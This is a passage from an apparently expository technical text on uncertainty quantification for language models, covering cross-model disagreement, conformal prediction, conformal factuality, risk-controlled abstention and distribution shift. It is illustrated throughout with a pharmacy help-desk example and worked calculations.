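In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found similar benefits for answers in prose. They compared ten replies from one model with two replies from each of five models by different vendors, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the average difference in meaning between one model's replies and those of the group. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.15 higher than that of agreement within a single model. In a separate test on SimpleQA,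 the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The improvement came partly from catching errors that repeated sampling misses. Among the 5% of answers on which a model's own replies agreed most closely, the other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Gains were smaller where several answers could be acceptable, because two models can then disagree without either being wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data may agree on an error, so the score can make an answer look more reliable than it is.

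These results are consistent with the evidence on shared errors, because a score can improve when models only sometimes fail differently, whereas the 94.2% for a vote requires their errors to be fully independent. The gains may be smaller for the strongest current models, since Kim and colleagues found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and most of the models in the two later studies are small. Many errors remained even where disagreement helped. When the models answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the best scores, accuracy was 69.2% with the cross-model score and 66.2% with agreement within one model.

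## Exchangeable labelled examples and sets that contain a correct answer

Conformal prediction uses marked answers to turn any uncertainty score, whether from agreement, stated confidence or disagreement between models, into a rule with a proven bound. In its basic form, the rule returns a set of answers instead of one, and the bound is on coverage, the probability that the set contains a correct answer.

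### Exchangeability and independence

The bound requires the labelled examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. They need not be independent.

Suppose the desk takes 1,000 of last month's questions and shuffles them. A pharmacist marks the model's answers to the first 999, and the last question stands in for the new one. If the model got exactly 200 of the 1,000 wrong and all 200 are among the first 999, the last answer must be right. The marks are therefore not independent, but they are still exchangeable because shuffling makes every order equally likely. If the desk kept the questions in date order and they got harder from week to week, exchangeability would fail.

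Careless filtering can also break exchangeability. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) keeps the calibration examples that the model got wrong. Removing them would leave examples that are easier than a typical new question, and the proof would no longer apply.

### From ranks to a threshold

In conformal prediction a high score usually means a poor fit between question and answer, the reverse of the direction so far. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this recipe for split conformal prediction, the most widely used version:

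1. Fix a score $s(x, y)$ for question $x$ and answer $y$ without using the calibration set.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the $n$ calibration questions.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

The new question has a correct answer too, and that answer has a score $S_{n+1}$, although nobody knows it yet. Together with the calibration scores, this makes $n+1$ scores of correct answers. They are exchangeable, because the same fixed function produces all of them from exchangeable examples. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. It is at most $\hat{q}$ exactly when it is one of the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores, so

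$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The returned set contains the correct answer exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}$, so this probability is the coverage.

With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $1000 \times 0.9 = 900$. The threshold is the 900th smallest score, and coverage is $900/1000$, or 90%. Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, rounding $k$ up puts coverage at most $1/(n+1)$ above the target. With only eight examples, $k$ would be 9 and there would be no ninth score, so the desk would have to return every possible answer. Avoiding this takes at least nine marked examples for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

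The proof assumes nothing about how the model works or how closely its scores track the truth. But the second step requires someone to know the correct answers. Under key B, the model's answers are wrong, and it gives the correct ones low probability. The correct answers therefore have high scores, which makes the threshold high and the sets large. The calibration scores differ between the two keys, even though the model's outputs are the same.

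### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new questions. Once the desk has its 999 examples, the threshold is fixed, and coverage over all future questions might be 89% or 91%.

How much it varies follows from a short argument, which *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) sets out. Replace each score by its percentile, meaning the proportion of all correct answers in the population that score no higher. If the scores are continuous and the examples are independent draws, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the percentile of the threshold, so it behaves like the 900th smallest of 999 random numbers between 0 and 1. That quantity has a Beta(900, 100) distribution, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of

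$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1001}} \approx 0.0095.$$

Coverage therefore typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point. Just under half of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about one in twenty gives coverage below 88.4%. With 99 examples instead of 999, the standard deviation would be about three points.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a desk gets a calibration set that gives too little coverage. A desk that wants at most a 5% chance ($\delta$) of coverage below 90% can use roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, whereas the guarantee on the mean requires only exchangeability.

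### A good score and a worthless one

Suppose the desk asks the model how long some eye drops keep once open and offers four options. We could score each option as 1 minus the model's probability for it, or we could give it a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the 900th smallest calibration score is 0.85 with the probability-based score. With the random score it will be close to 0.90, because the scores of the 999 correct answers are then random numbers between 0 and 1.

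| Option | Model's probability | Good score | In the set (0.85 or less) | Random score | In the set (0.90 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.42 | Yes |
| Two weeks | 0.20 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.77 | Yes |
| Three months | 0.07 | 0.93 | No | 0.95 | No |
| One week | 0.03 | 0.97 | No | 0.12 | Yes |

Both procedures have 90% coverage on average over questions. The random score includes each option with probability 0.9, so its sets contain 3.6 of the four options on average. About two thirds of them contain all four. These sets are as large for easy questions as for hard ones. With the good score, the set contains two options here, and only one when the model gives a single option a probability above 0.85. A constant score would be worse than either, because every answer would tie with the threshold and every set would contain all four.

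Like the AUROC, the sets depend only on the order of the scores, so a score on the wrong scale gives the same sets. The sets are small when the score separates correct answers from wrong ones across all questions. For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score "the single most important decision" in practice.

In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a better score can shrink the sets. They trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to predict the right option, then averaged its predictions over several rewordings of each question. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks with six options per question, their sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on the model's raw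 probabilities, and coverage generally stayed near the target. Most of the reduction came from the classifier, which needs its own labelled training questions.

The same procedure can use the heuristic scores from earlier sections. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scores sampled replies to open-ended questions by their agreement with one another, and also credits a reply for resembling replies with other meanings. The set consists of the sampled replies that pass the threshold. As with TECP, the guarantee covers only questions for which at least one sampled reply is correct.

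### Sampling until the set is likely to contain a good answer

Split conformal prediction checks every possible answer against the threshold. That is easy with four options but impossible with free text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling and use the calibration questions to decide when to stop:

1. Draw a reply from the model.
2. Discard it if the model's probability for it is too low, or if it is too similar to a reply already in the set.
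3. Otherwise add it to the set. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, for example if the set contains a reply with a high enough probability.
4. If not, draw again, up to a limit of 20 replies.

The procedure has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping. To choose them, the developer runs many combinations on the calibration questions and counts each one's misses, the questions for which the set contains no acceptable reply. Each combination gets a p-value, the probability of that many misses or fewer if the true miss rate were $\alpha$. Suppose a combination misses on 80 of 1,000 questions and $\alpha$ is 10%. A true miss rate of 10% would give 80 misses or fewer about 1.8% of the time, so with $\delta = 5\%$ the developer could accept this combination if it were the only candidate.

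Trying many combinations increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest correction for ten candidates divides $\delta$ by ten, and 1.8% would then fail. Quach and colleagues use a less strict method. They order the candidates using part of the calibration data, then test them one after another on the rest. Among those that pass, they pick the one that best balances small sets and few unnecessary draws.

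The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the returned set contains at least one acceptable reply with probability at least $1-\alpha$ on a new question. This guarantee requires independent draws. If no combination passes, the procedure returns nothing.

The experiments covered trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, using models that are long out of date, such as LLaMA-13B. Over 100 trials for each task, the average miss rate often equalled the target but never exceeded it. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted replies. For the longer texts, counting replies gave sets of comparable size.

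How many replies the procedure needs depends on how often the model is right. If each reply were acceptable with a known probability $p$, independently of the others, the set would reach the target after

$$\frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

replies, rounded up. For $\alpha = 0.1$ that is 7 replies if $p = 0.3$ and 45 if $p = 0.05$. With a limit of 20, the second set would contain an acceptable reply only 64% of the time, so no stopping rule could meet a 90% target on questions like these.

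Sets can also meet the coverage target and still be too large to use. Coverage of 90% means that 90% of sets contain a correct answer, not that 90% of the replies in each set are right. If a set holds five different shelf lives for the same drops, at least four of them are wrong. A pharmacist might find two candidates helpful, but a customer with an open bottle needs one answer.

### Deleting claims until the rest is likely to be true

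Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a method that returns a single text, made less specific until it is likely to be true. The text implicitly defines a set containing every statement that implies it. "The drops keep for no more than three months" follows from both "they keep for two weeks" and "they keep for four weeks", so it is true in either case. Weakening a text or deleting claims from it adds statements to its implicit set. The text is correct when this set contains the true answer, so correctness is a form of coverage.

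In their experiments the model writes a full answer, a second prompt splits it into separate claims, and each claim gets a score. Here a high score again means more trustworthy. The software deletes every claim below a threshold and merges the rest. Suppose one of the desk's calibration answers looks like this:

| Claim | Score | True |
|---|---|---|
| The drops relieve dry eyes | 0.95 | Yes |
| They contain no preservative | 0.80 | Yes |
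| They keep for four weeks once open | 0.60 | No |
| They should stay below 25 °C | 0.50 | Yes |

The lowest threshold that leaves only true claims in this answer is just above 0.60, although it also removes the correct storage advice. The desk calculates this threshold for each of the 999 calibration answers and takes the 900th smallest, say 0.75. From then on, it deletes every claim that scores below 0.75.

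As in the earlier proof, the new answer's lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so with 90% probability it is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration value. In general, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over both the calibration set and the new question, every remaining claim follows from the reference that the grader uses. A safe threshold always exists because an empty text counts as correct.

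Mohri and Hashimoto marked 50 of GPT-4's answers by hand on each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how many of five further answers contained it. On biographies, deleting about half the claims raised the proportion of answers with no false claim from between 25% and 30% to about 80%. Most answers lost about half their claims at the 80% target, so the method was not simply deleting every claim from the difficult ones. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the proportion with no false claim from 78% to 93%. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised it by roughly 15 points from 75%, and stricter thresholds brought it to 95%.

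These figures come from sets of only 50 answers. To check the guarantee, the researchers repeatedly split each set in half, using 25 answers to set the threshold and the other 25 to measure the result. The proportion of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The same reasoning that gave the Beta distribution predicts about eleven points for an 80% target and seven for a 90% target, so this spread is expected for samples of this size. A threshold based on 25 answers would be risky to deploy, even though the guarantee holds on average.

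The method can also delete every claim. Suppose the desk scores each claim by the proportion of ten replies that contain it, and more than 10% of its calibration answers include a false claim that appears in all ten. No threshold up to 1 removes those false claims, so with $\alpha = 10\%$ the 900th smallest value lies above 1 and every text comes out empty. Breaking ties at random would keep some claims, but it couldn't favour the true ones. Unanimous false claims could easily be this common on hard questions, given how many unanimous answers were wrong in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

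A text with gaps may be of little use even when all its claims are true. A mathematical solution that lacks its third step doesn't establish the result, and a later step may make no sense without it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore account for which claims depend on which others. The theorem also assumes that merging neither adds nor removes a claim, but Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for the merging, and it could introduce a new error while smoothing the text.

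### Choosing among whole answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids gaps by leaving each answer intact and changing which answer the user sees. The method draws 20 complete answers to each question and adds a refusal, such as "I don't know". The refusal has a fixed weight of 0.1, and the 20 answers share the remaining 0.9. Another language model scores each claim from 0 to 1, and an answer's score is the product of its claim scores. The method then removes every answer that scores below a threshold and picks one of the remaining options at random, in proportion to their weights.

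Suppose five of the 20 answers pass and one of the five contains a false claim. Each answer has a weight of 0.045 and the refusal has a weight of 0.1, so the remaining weights add up to $5 \times 0.045 + 0.1 = 0.325$. The user sees the false claim with probability $0.045/0.325 \approx 14\%$ and a refusal with probability $0.1/0.325 \approx 31\%$. If no answer passes, the system always refuses.

To calibrate the threshold, the researchers compute the probability of a false claim for every calibration question at every threshold. Raising the threshold can occasionally make this probability worse, by removing a correct answer and leaving a wrong one. They therefore replace it with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. The final threshold is the lowest at which these values, added up over the calibration questions, satisfy

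$$\frac{\text{sum of the values} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst case on the new question. With 999 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the sum can be at most 99, an average of 9.9%.

The guarantee is that the output contains a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, averaged over the calibration set, the new question and the random draws. It holds without approximation when the system chooses from a finite batch of answers, as in the example. When the system samples from the model's full distribution above the threshold, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of draws per calibration question grows.

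Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with their own version of deletion, using Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. On the biographies, both methods met their targets at every level. On the mathematics problems, deletion left a very large share of solutions incomplete once the target for fully correct outputs reached 60%. The new method left fewer incomplete, and the solutions it did give were complete more often as the target rose.

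The results for biographies were less clear. When refusals were excluded, the new method's biographies were more complete and more helpful at strict targets. But when refusals were included, deletion got better ratings, because the judge rated a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". When the new method did answer, its biographies were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. The judge, GPT-5.4, also labelled which claims were true, so human readers might rank the two methods differently.

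Like deletion, this method counts an output with no claims as correct. If the desk sets $\alpha$ at 10% and the system refuses half the questions, up to 20% of the answers customers receive can contain a false claim without violating the guarantee.

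## Bounding the error rate among the answers given

A system that may decline to answer has two error rates. The selective risk is the error rate among the questions it chooses to answer. The joint rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, counting a refusal as harmless. One follows from the other:

$$\text{joint rate} = \text{selective risk} \times \text{share of questions answered}.$$

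The guarantee from Emmenegger and colleagues limits the joint rate, so refusals can make room for errors. Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 questions and gives 50 wrong answers:

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Joint rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 500 | 50 | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | 50 | 5% | 25% |

The desk can meet a joint target even with a worthless score. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions, the desk can answer a random quarter of them and refuse the rest. The joint rate, which is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, is then 5%, but a customer who gets an answer still has a 20% chance of getting a wrong one. A pharmacy chain that wants to cap the number of wrong answers it gives out each month might care about the joint rate, but the customer needs a limit on the selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions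 answered.

### A bound on the joint rate

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) limits the joint rate. The system draws several replies to a question and asks the same model which ones match. It picks the reply with the most matches and uses the number of matches as the score. If the score is below a threshold, the system answers "I don't know".

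They set the threshold by conformal risk control, a method from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues that extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal. The system uses the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given on the calibration set} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 marked questions and a target of 5%, the desk may give at most 49 wrong answers. It would still pass if it answered only 200 questions and got 49 of them wrong, an error rate of 24.5% among the answers given.

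The proof requires exchangeable data and a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The joint rate meets the second condition because a stricter threshold can only remove answers. But the selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if the highest-scoring answer is wrong, a threshold that lets through only that answer has a selective risk of 100% on the calibration set.

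This promise holds on average over calibration sets, so it guarantees little about the one set that the desk has. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, implies that the joint rate reaches $\alpha/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. If both are 5%, then $\alpha/\delta$ is 100% and the bound rules nothing out. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get a better bound by splitting the calibration set into three parts and computing a threshold from each. Any one threshold has a joint rate above $e\alpha$, or 13.6%, with probability at most $1/e$. All three exceed that rate with probability at most $e^{-3} \approx 5\%$. The strictest threshold has the lowest joint rate, so the desk can use it and be 95% confident of a joint rate of at most 13.6%.

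Hoeffding's inequality can give the same confidence for the original 5% target, but its margin for 999 questions is 3.9 percentage points. The desk could then give wrong answers to at most about 1.1% of the calibration questions, compared with 4.9% under conformal risk control.

In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept the joint rate within its target. On a dataset with long responses, it refused fewer questions than a method that used the model's log probabilities as the score, and on TriviaQA the two methods refused about the same number.

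Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that selective risk is the more useful quantity, since anyone can see whether the system has answered. They try to bound it through Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{P(\text{answered} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{answered})}.$$

The formula uses the accuracy on the calibration set for $P(\text{right})$ as if it were exact. If 80 of 100 calibration answers are right, the true accuracy could still be about 72%. Suppose the system answers 80% of all questions and 90% of those it would get right. The formula then gives an accuracy among the answers given of 90% if $P(\text{right})$ is 80%, but only 81% if it is 72%. As it stands, the result is an estimate of the selective risk, not a proven bound on it.

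### From a count of errors to a limit

*COIN* bounds the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers. If the questions are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, this rate is at most $\alpha$.

For a threshold that the desk fixes in advance, the argument is short. Each calibration answer that passes is wrong with the same unknown probability $R$, independently of the others. If $m$ answers pass, the number of wrong ones has a binomial distribution. Once the desk has counted $w$ errors, the Clopper–Pearson limit, also called the exact binomial limit, is the value of $R$ that solves

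$$P(\text{Binomial}(m, R) \le w) = \delta.$$

Suppose 500 answers pass and 10 are wrong, an observed rate of 2%. With $\delta = 5\%$, the exact limit is about 3.4%. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$0.02 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 500}} \approx 7.5\%.$$

Hoeffding's margin is the same for every error rate, so it has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where error counts vary most. Counts vary much less at 2%, and the exact method accounts for this.

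In *COIN*, the Hoeffding version kept 92% of the correct answers for Vicuna-13B at a target of 25%, while the exact version kept 79%, even though the exact limit is never above Hoeffding's for the same counts. The likely cause is that the experiment recorded this share as zero for any trial in which the error rate on the test questions exceeded the target. The exact version accepts more answers, so its error rate is closer to the target and exceeds it by chance in more trials.

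If no accepted answer is wrong, the exact limit solves $(1-R)^m = \delta$. The table shows how many error-free answers each method needs for a given target at 95% confidence:

| Target | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

These are minimum numbers, and a desk that collects only the minimum will often fail to establish the bound. One error among the answers raises the exact requirement for a 1% bound from 299 answers to 473. A rule with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the target, produces 299 answers without an error only about 22% of the time.

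The counts refer to answers that pass the threshold. If one answer in five passes, the desk needs about 1,500 questions to collect 299 such answers. But if the threshold is fixed in advance, the pharmacist has to mark only the answers that pass.

The choice of limit made a large difference in Dong and Shinnou's experiments. They split TriviaQA at random into calibration and test halves 100 times and set a target error rate of 5%. For Qwen2.5-14B, which got 8.8% of all questions wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gave no usable threshold in any split. The exact method gave one in every split, and the model then answered 62% of the test questions.

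### Choosing a threshold

The desk will normally want to try many thresholds and keep the one that answers the most questions. Testing many thresholds breaks the bound, because each extra test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass. Quach and colleagues had to correct for the same problem.

Suppose the score is worthless and every answer has just over a 5% chance of being wrong, so that no threshold meets a 5% target. The desk sorts its marked answers by score and tests four thresholds, each with the exact 95% limit:

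| Answers that pass | Errors allowed | Chance that this or a stricter threshold has been approved |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |

Each test alone passes a bad threshold less than 5% of the time. But the desk deploys a bad threshold if any of the four tests passes one, and the chance of that is more than twice the stated failure probability. Testing more thresholds raises that chance further.

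Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds (the Bonferroni correction) makes the bound valid again but requires more data. With four thresholds, the desk would need 86 error-free answers to certify an error rate of at most 5%, up from 59. With 200 thresholds, it would need 162.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. Before looking at the marks, the desk lists its thresholds, usually from strict to loose. It tests each one at the full $\delta$, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. The desk can approve a threshold whose true error rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if it approves the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. In the example, the test with 59 answers fails more than 95% of the time, and the desk then never runs the other three. The argument holds even if the error rate goes up and down along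 the list. But an unlucky early failure stops the search before it reaches thresholds that would have passed.

The desk should also start its list with a threshold that lets through enough calibration answers. The rule printed in *COIN* requires every stricter threshold to pass, including one that lets through a single answer. Even if that answer is right, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 95%, so the search could never get past that threshold. The desk may use the scores, but not the marks, to choose where to start.

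The main theorem of Dong and Shinnou uses a fixed list of thresholds and divides $\delta$ by its length, but their printed algorithm tests every calibration score at the full $\delta$, continues after failures and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but the proof for that method applies only if testing stops at the first failure. One of their results seems to reflect this error. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the algorithm found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and those thresholds had an average error rate of 5.5% on the test half. This is weak evidence, because the thresholds let through only about 4% of the questions and the splits reuse the same data.

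Both repairs belong to Learn then Test, a general framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues. For each threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds $\alpha$ and certifies the threshold if the marked data reject that hypothesis. The error measure need not fall as the threshold gets stricter, so the framework can handle selective risk. The four methods therefore promise different things:

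- Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss on a new question at or below $\alpha$, on average over calibration sets, for any bounded loss that never rises as the rule gets stricter.
- Conformal abstention, in its basic form, makes that promise for the joint rate.
- Learn then Test promises that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set, every certified threshold keeps the chosen error measure at or below $\alpha$.
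- *COIN* applies the Learn then Test promise to selective risk.

### How many questions the system must decline

No calibration method can meet a target below the base risk without declining some questions. Kotte derives the smallest possible share. Let $p$ be the share of questions that the system answers. The base risk $\mu$ is the sum of two parts:

- errors on answered questions, which make up at most $\alpha p$ of all questions if the selective risk is at most $\alpha$;
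- errors on declined questions, which make up at most $1-p$, the case where the model would have been wrong on every one.

Hence $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, and rearranging gives

$$1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

For $\mu = 0.24$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, the system must decline at least $0.14/0.90 \approx 15.6\%$ of questions. If it would get 240 of 1,000 questions wrong, it could decline 156 of those 240, leaving 84 errors among 844 answers, or just under 10%. If it declined only 155, the error rate would still be just over 10%.

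Only a score that picks out wrong answers perfectly can reach this floor. The floor itself depends on the model and the task. These are the figures from Kotte for two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a target of 10%:

| Task | Base risk, 3B model | Floor | Base risk, 72B model | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| NQ Open | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
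| Humanities exam questions | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |

Current models make fewer errors on these tasks, so their floors should be lower. A desk can compute the floor before it calibrates anything, but it has to estimate $\mu$ from marked answers. With 1,000 marked answers, the allowance for sampling error is about 4.3 percentage points, so an estimated floor of 15.6% has a 95% lower limit of 11.3%.

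### Certification in practice

In a single-author preprint, Kotte tested these ideas on language models in 716 configurations, each a combination of model, dataset, score and target. The targets ranged from 5% to 20%, and $\delta$ was 10%. Kotte calls the procedure conformal risk control, but it tests thresholds in a fixed order and provides the Learn then Test guarantee on selective risk.

The study compares three ways to decide whether a threshold passes. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. The empirical Bernstein bound has a narrower margin when the marks vary little. The third method is a betting game that starts with a stake of 1 and bets, answer by answer, that the error rate is below the target. If the rate is at or above the target, the bets don't gain on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows to 10 is at most 10%. A threshold therefore passes if the stake reaches 10.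 The last column follows from Kotte's formulas:

| Method | Certified out of 716 | Over target on test data | Error-free answers needed for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 0 | 150 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 0 | 71 |
| Betting | 80 | 0 | 49 |

Most of the successes came from easy cases. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations in which the marks varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. The 88 probably come mostly from one task, extracting fields from templated text, where the average error was about 3%. With a much looser target of 40%, the best method certified 28% of the score configurations for finding names and 13% of those for question answering.

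Kotte attributes the low counts at strict targets to the floor, because the base risk exceeded the target on most tasks. The floor means that the system must decline many questions, but a rule that does so can still pass. The search order probably contributed too. Each search began with the strictest threshold that let through at least 20 calibration answers, and it stopped at the first failure. Even with a target of 20%, twenty error-free answers are too few for any of the three methods, so the search would have ended at its first step unless many answers shared the top scores. The failures therefore don't show that the targets were impossible to meet.

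The record is less clean in an appendix table, which keeps values from the original run and marks 29 cases in which the test error exceeded the target, 22 of them for a single model, Ministral-8B. The table probably comes from an earlier version of the analysis, which searched the thresholds without a fixed order. If so, the selection problem may explain these cases, although the earlier version also differed in other ways.

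Kotte's heuristic thresholds broke a 10% error target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, about as often as a guarantee with $\delta = 0.1$ would permit, and declined 85% to 87% of questions. The certified rules never broke the target in the main run, but that result excludes every setting in which the procedure certified nothing, so it covers mainly the easier ones. The advantage of the certified rules is a proven limit on how often they break the target. That limit applies only to questions like those in the calibration set, and when Kotte moved thresholds to other datasets, most of them broke the target.

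### Answering more questions with a better score

The choice of score determines how many questions the system can answer under a given bound. When each answer is either right or wrong, the system must decline at least the floor plus an extra share of questions caused by the score's imperfect ranking. A better score can reduce only the extra share.

Suppose the desk has 1,000 marked answers, 200 of them wrong, and two scores for the same answers. One is agreement among repeated replies, and the other also uses a second model. The desk sets $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 5% and tests thresholds from strict to loose with the exact method:

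| Answers that pass | Wrong, agreement only | 95% limit | Wrong, with second model | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4.5% | 2 | 3.1% |
| 400 | 16 | 6.0% | 5 | 2.6% |
| 600 | not tested | | 16 | 4.0% |
| 800 | not tested | | 60 | 9.2% |

The desk can answer 20% of questions using agreement alone and 60% using the better score, with the same guarantee in both cases. The floor on the share of questions it must decline is 15.8%, so a perfect score would let it answer about 84%, ignoring the margin for sampling error.

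The results that Dong and Shinnou report for CommonsenseQA show how far real scores can be from the floor. The score was semantic entropy, the target was 10%, and the last column follows from the base risk:

| Model | Base risk | Questions declined | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.2% | 19.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 86.8% | 27.4% |

Vicuna-13B makes somewhat more errors than LLaMA-3.1-8B, which raises its floor by about 8 percentage points, but its refusal rate is 48 points higher. Most of that difference is probably due to semantic entropy sorting its answers poorly. Part of each gap between the last two columns comes from the margin for sampling error, and the missing stopping rule may have made the refusal rates slightly too low.

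Small improvements in ranking may not help certify more configurations. Kotte combined several scores into one using separate training data, which raised the AUROC by 0.004 on average, but the combined score certified no configurations beyond those the individual scores had already certified. The choice among individual scores mattered more for ranking. On TriviaQA, agreement among ten replies had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

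## When deployment differs from the labelled examples

Conformal prediction and the risk bounds assume that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, so that they could have come in any order. Bounds for one particular calibration set also need independent draws from one distribution. Suppose the help desk marks 1,000 answers in March and keeps the resulting threshold for the rest of the year. The assumption can fail in at least six ways:

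- The chain starts selling veterinary medicines, and customers ask about doses for dogs, which no calibration question covered.
- A manufacturer cuts the shelf life of some eye drops from four weeks to two. The model's answer and its score stay the same, but the answer is now wrong.
- The vendor replaces the model with a newer version, or a developer adds a line to the prompt, and the scores change.
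- A product recall in March brings in a hundred near-identical questions, so the calibration set holds fewer distinct questions than its size suggests.
- Customers reword a question that the desk has declined and try again until they get an answer.
- The model first looks up a product page and then answers from it. If the pharmacist marked only answers that started from the right page, a wrong lookup produces an input unlike any in the calibration set.

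Near-duplicates mainly violate independence. With sixty error-free answers, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% if the answers are independent. If they come from three questions that customers asked twenty times each, the desk has only three independent results, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to $1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 63\%$. Exchangeability can still hold if recall questions keep arriving at the same rate, but it fails once the recall is over.

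Customers who reword unanswered questions can push the error rate above its bound, even if the model and the customers' needs stay the same. Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers ask easy questions, which the desk always answers, with 2% errors. The other 200 ask hard questions. Each wording of a hard question has a 10% chance of passing the threshold, and half the answers that pass are wrong. On first attempts the desk gives 820 answers, of which 26 are wrong, or 3.2%. If the 200 customers try up to five wordings each, about 41% of them get an answer. The desk then gives 882 answers, of which 57 are wrong, or 6.5%, so a 5% limit that held for first attempts no longer holds.

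Errors also add up in tasks with several steps. Even if each of three steps has at most a 5% chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere could be as high as 15%.

### Settings that change after calibration

A developer can break exchangeability without retraining the model or changing the questions. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied temperature (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0) and numerical precision (16, 8 and 4 bits), two settings that companies often adjust to save memory or suit a product. They tested the 12 combinations on eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks with fixed answer options.

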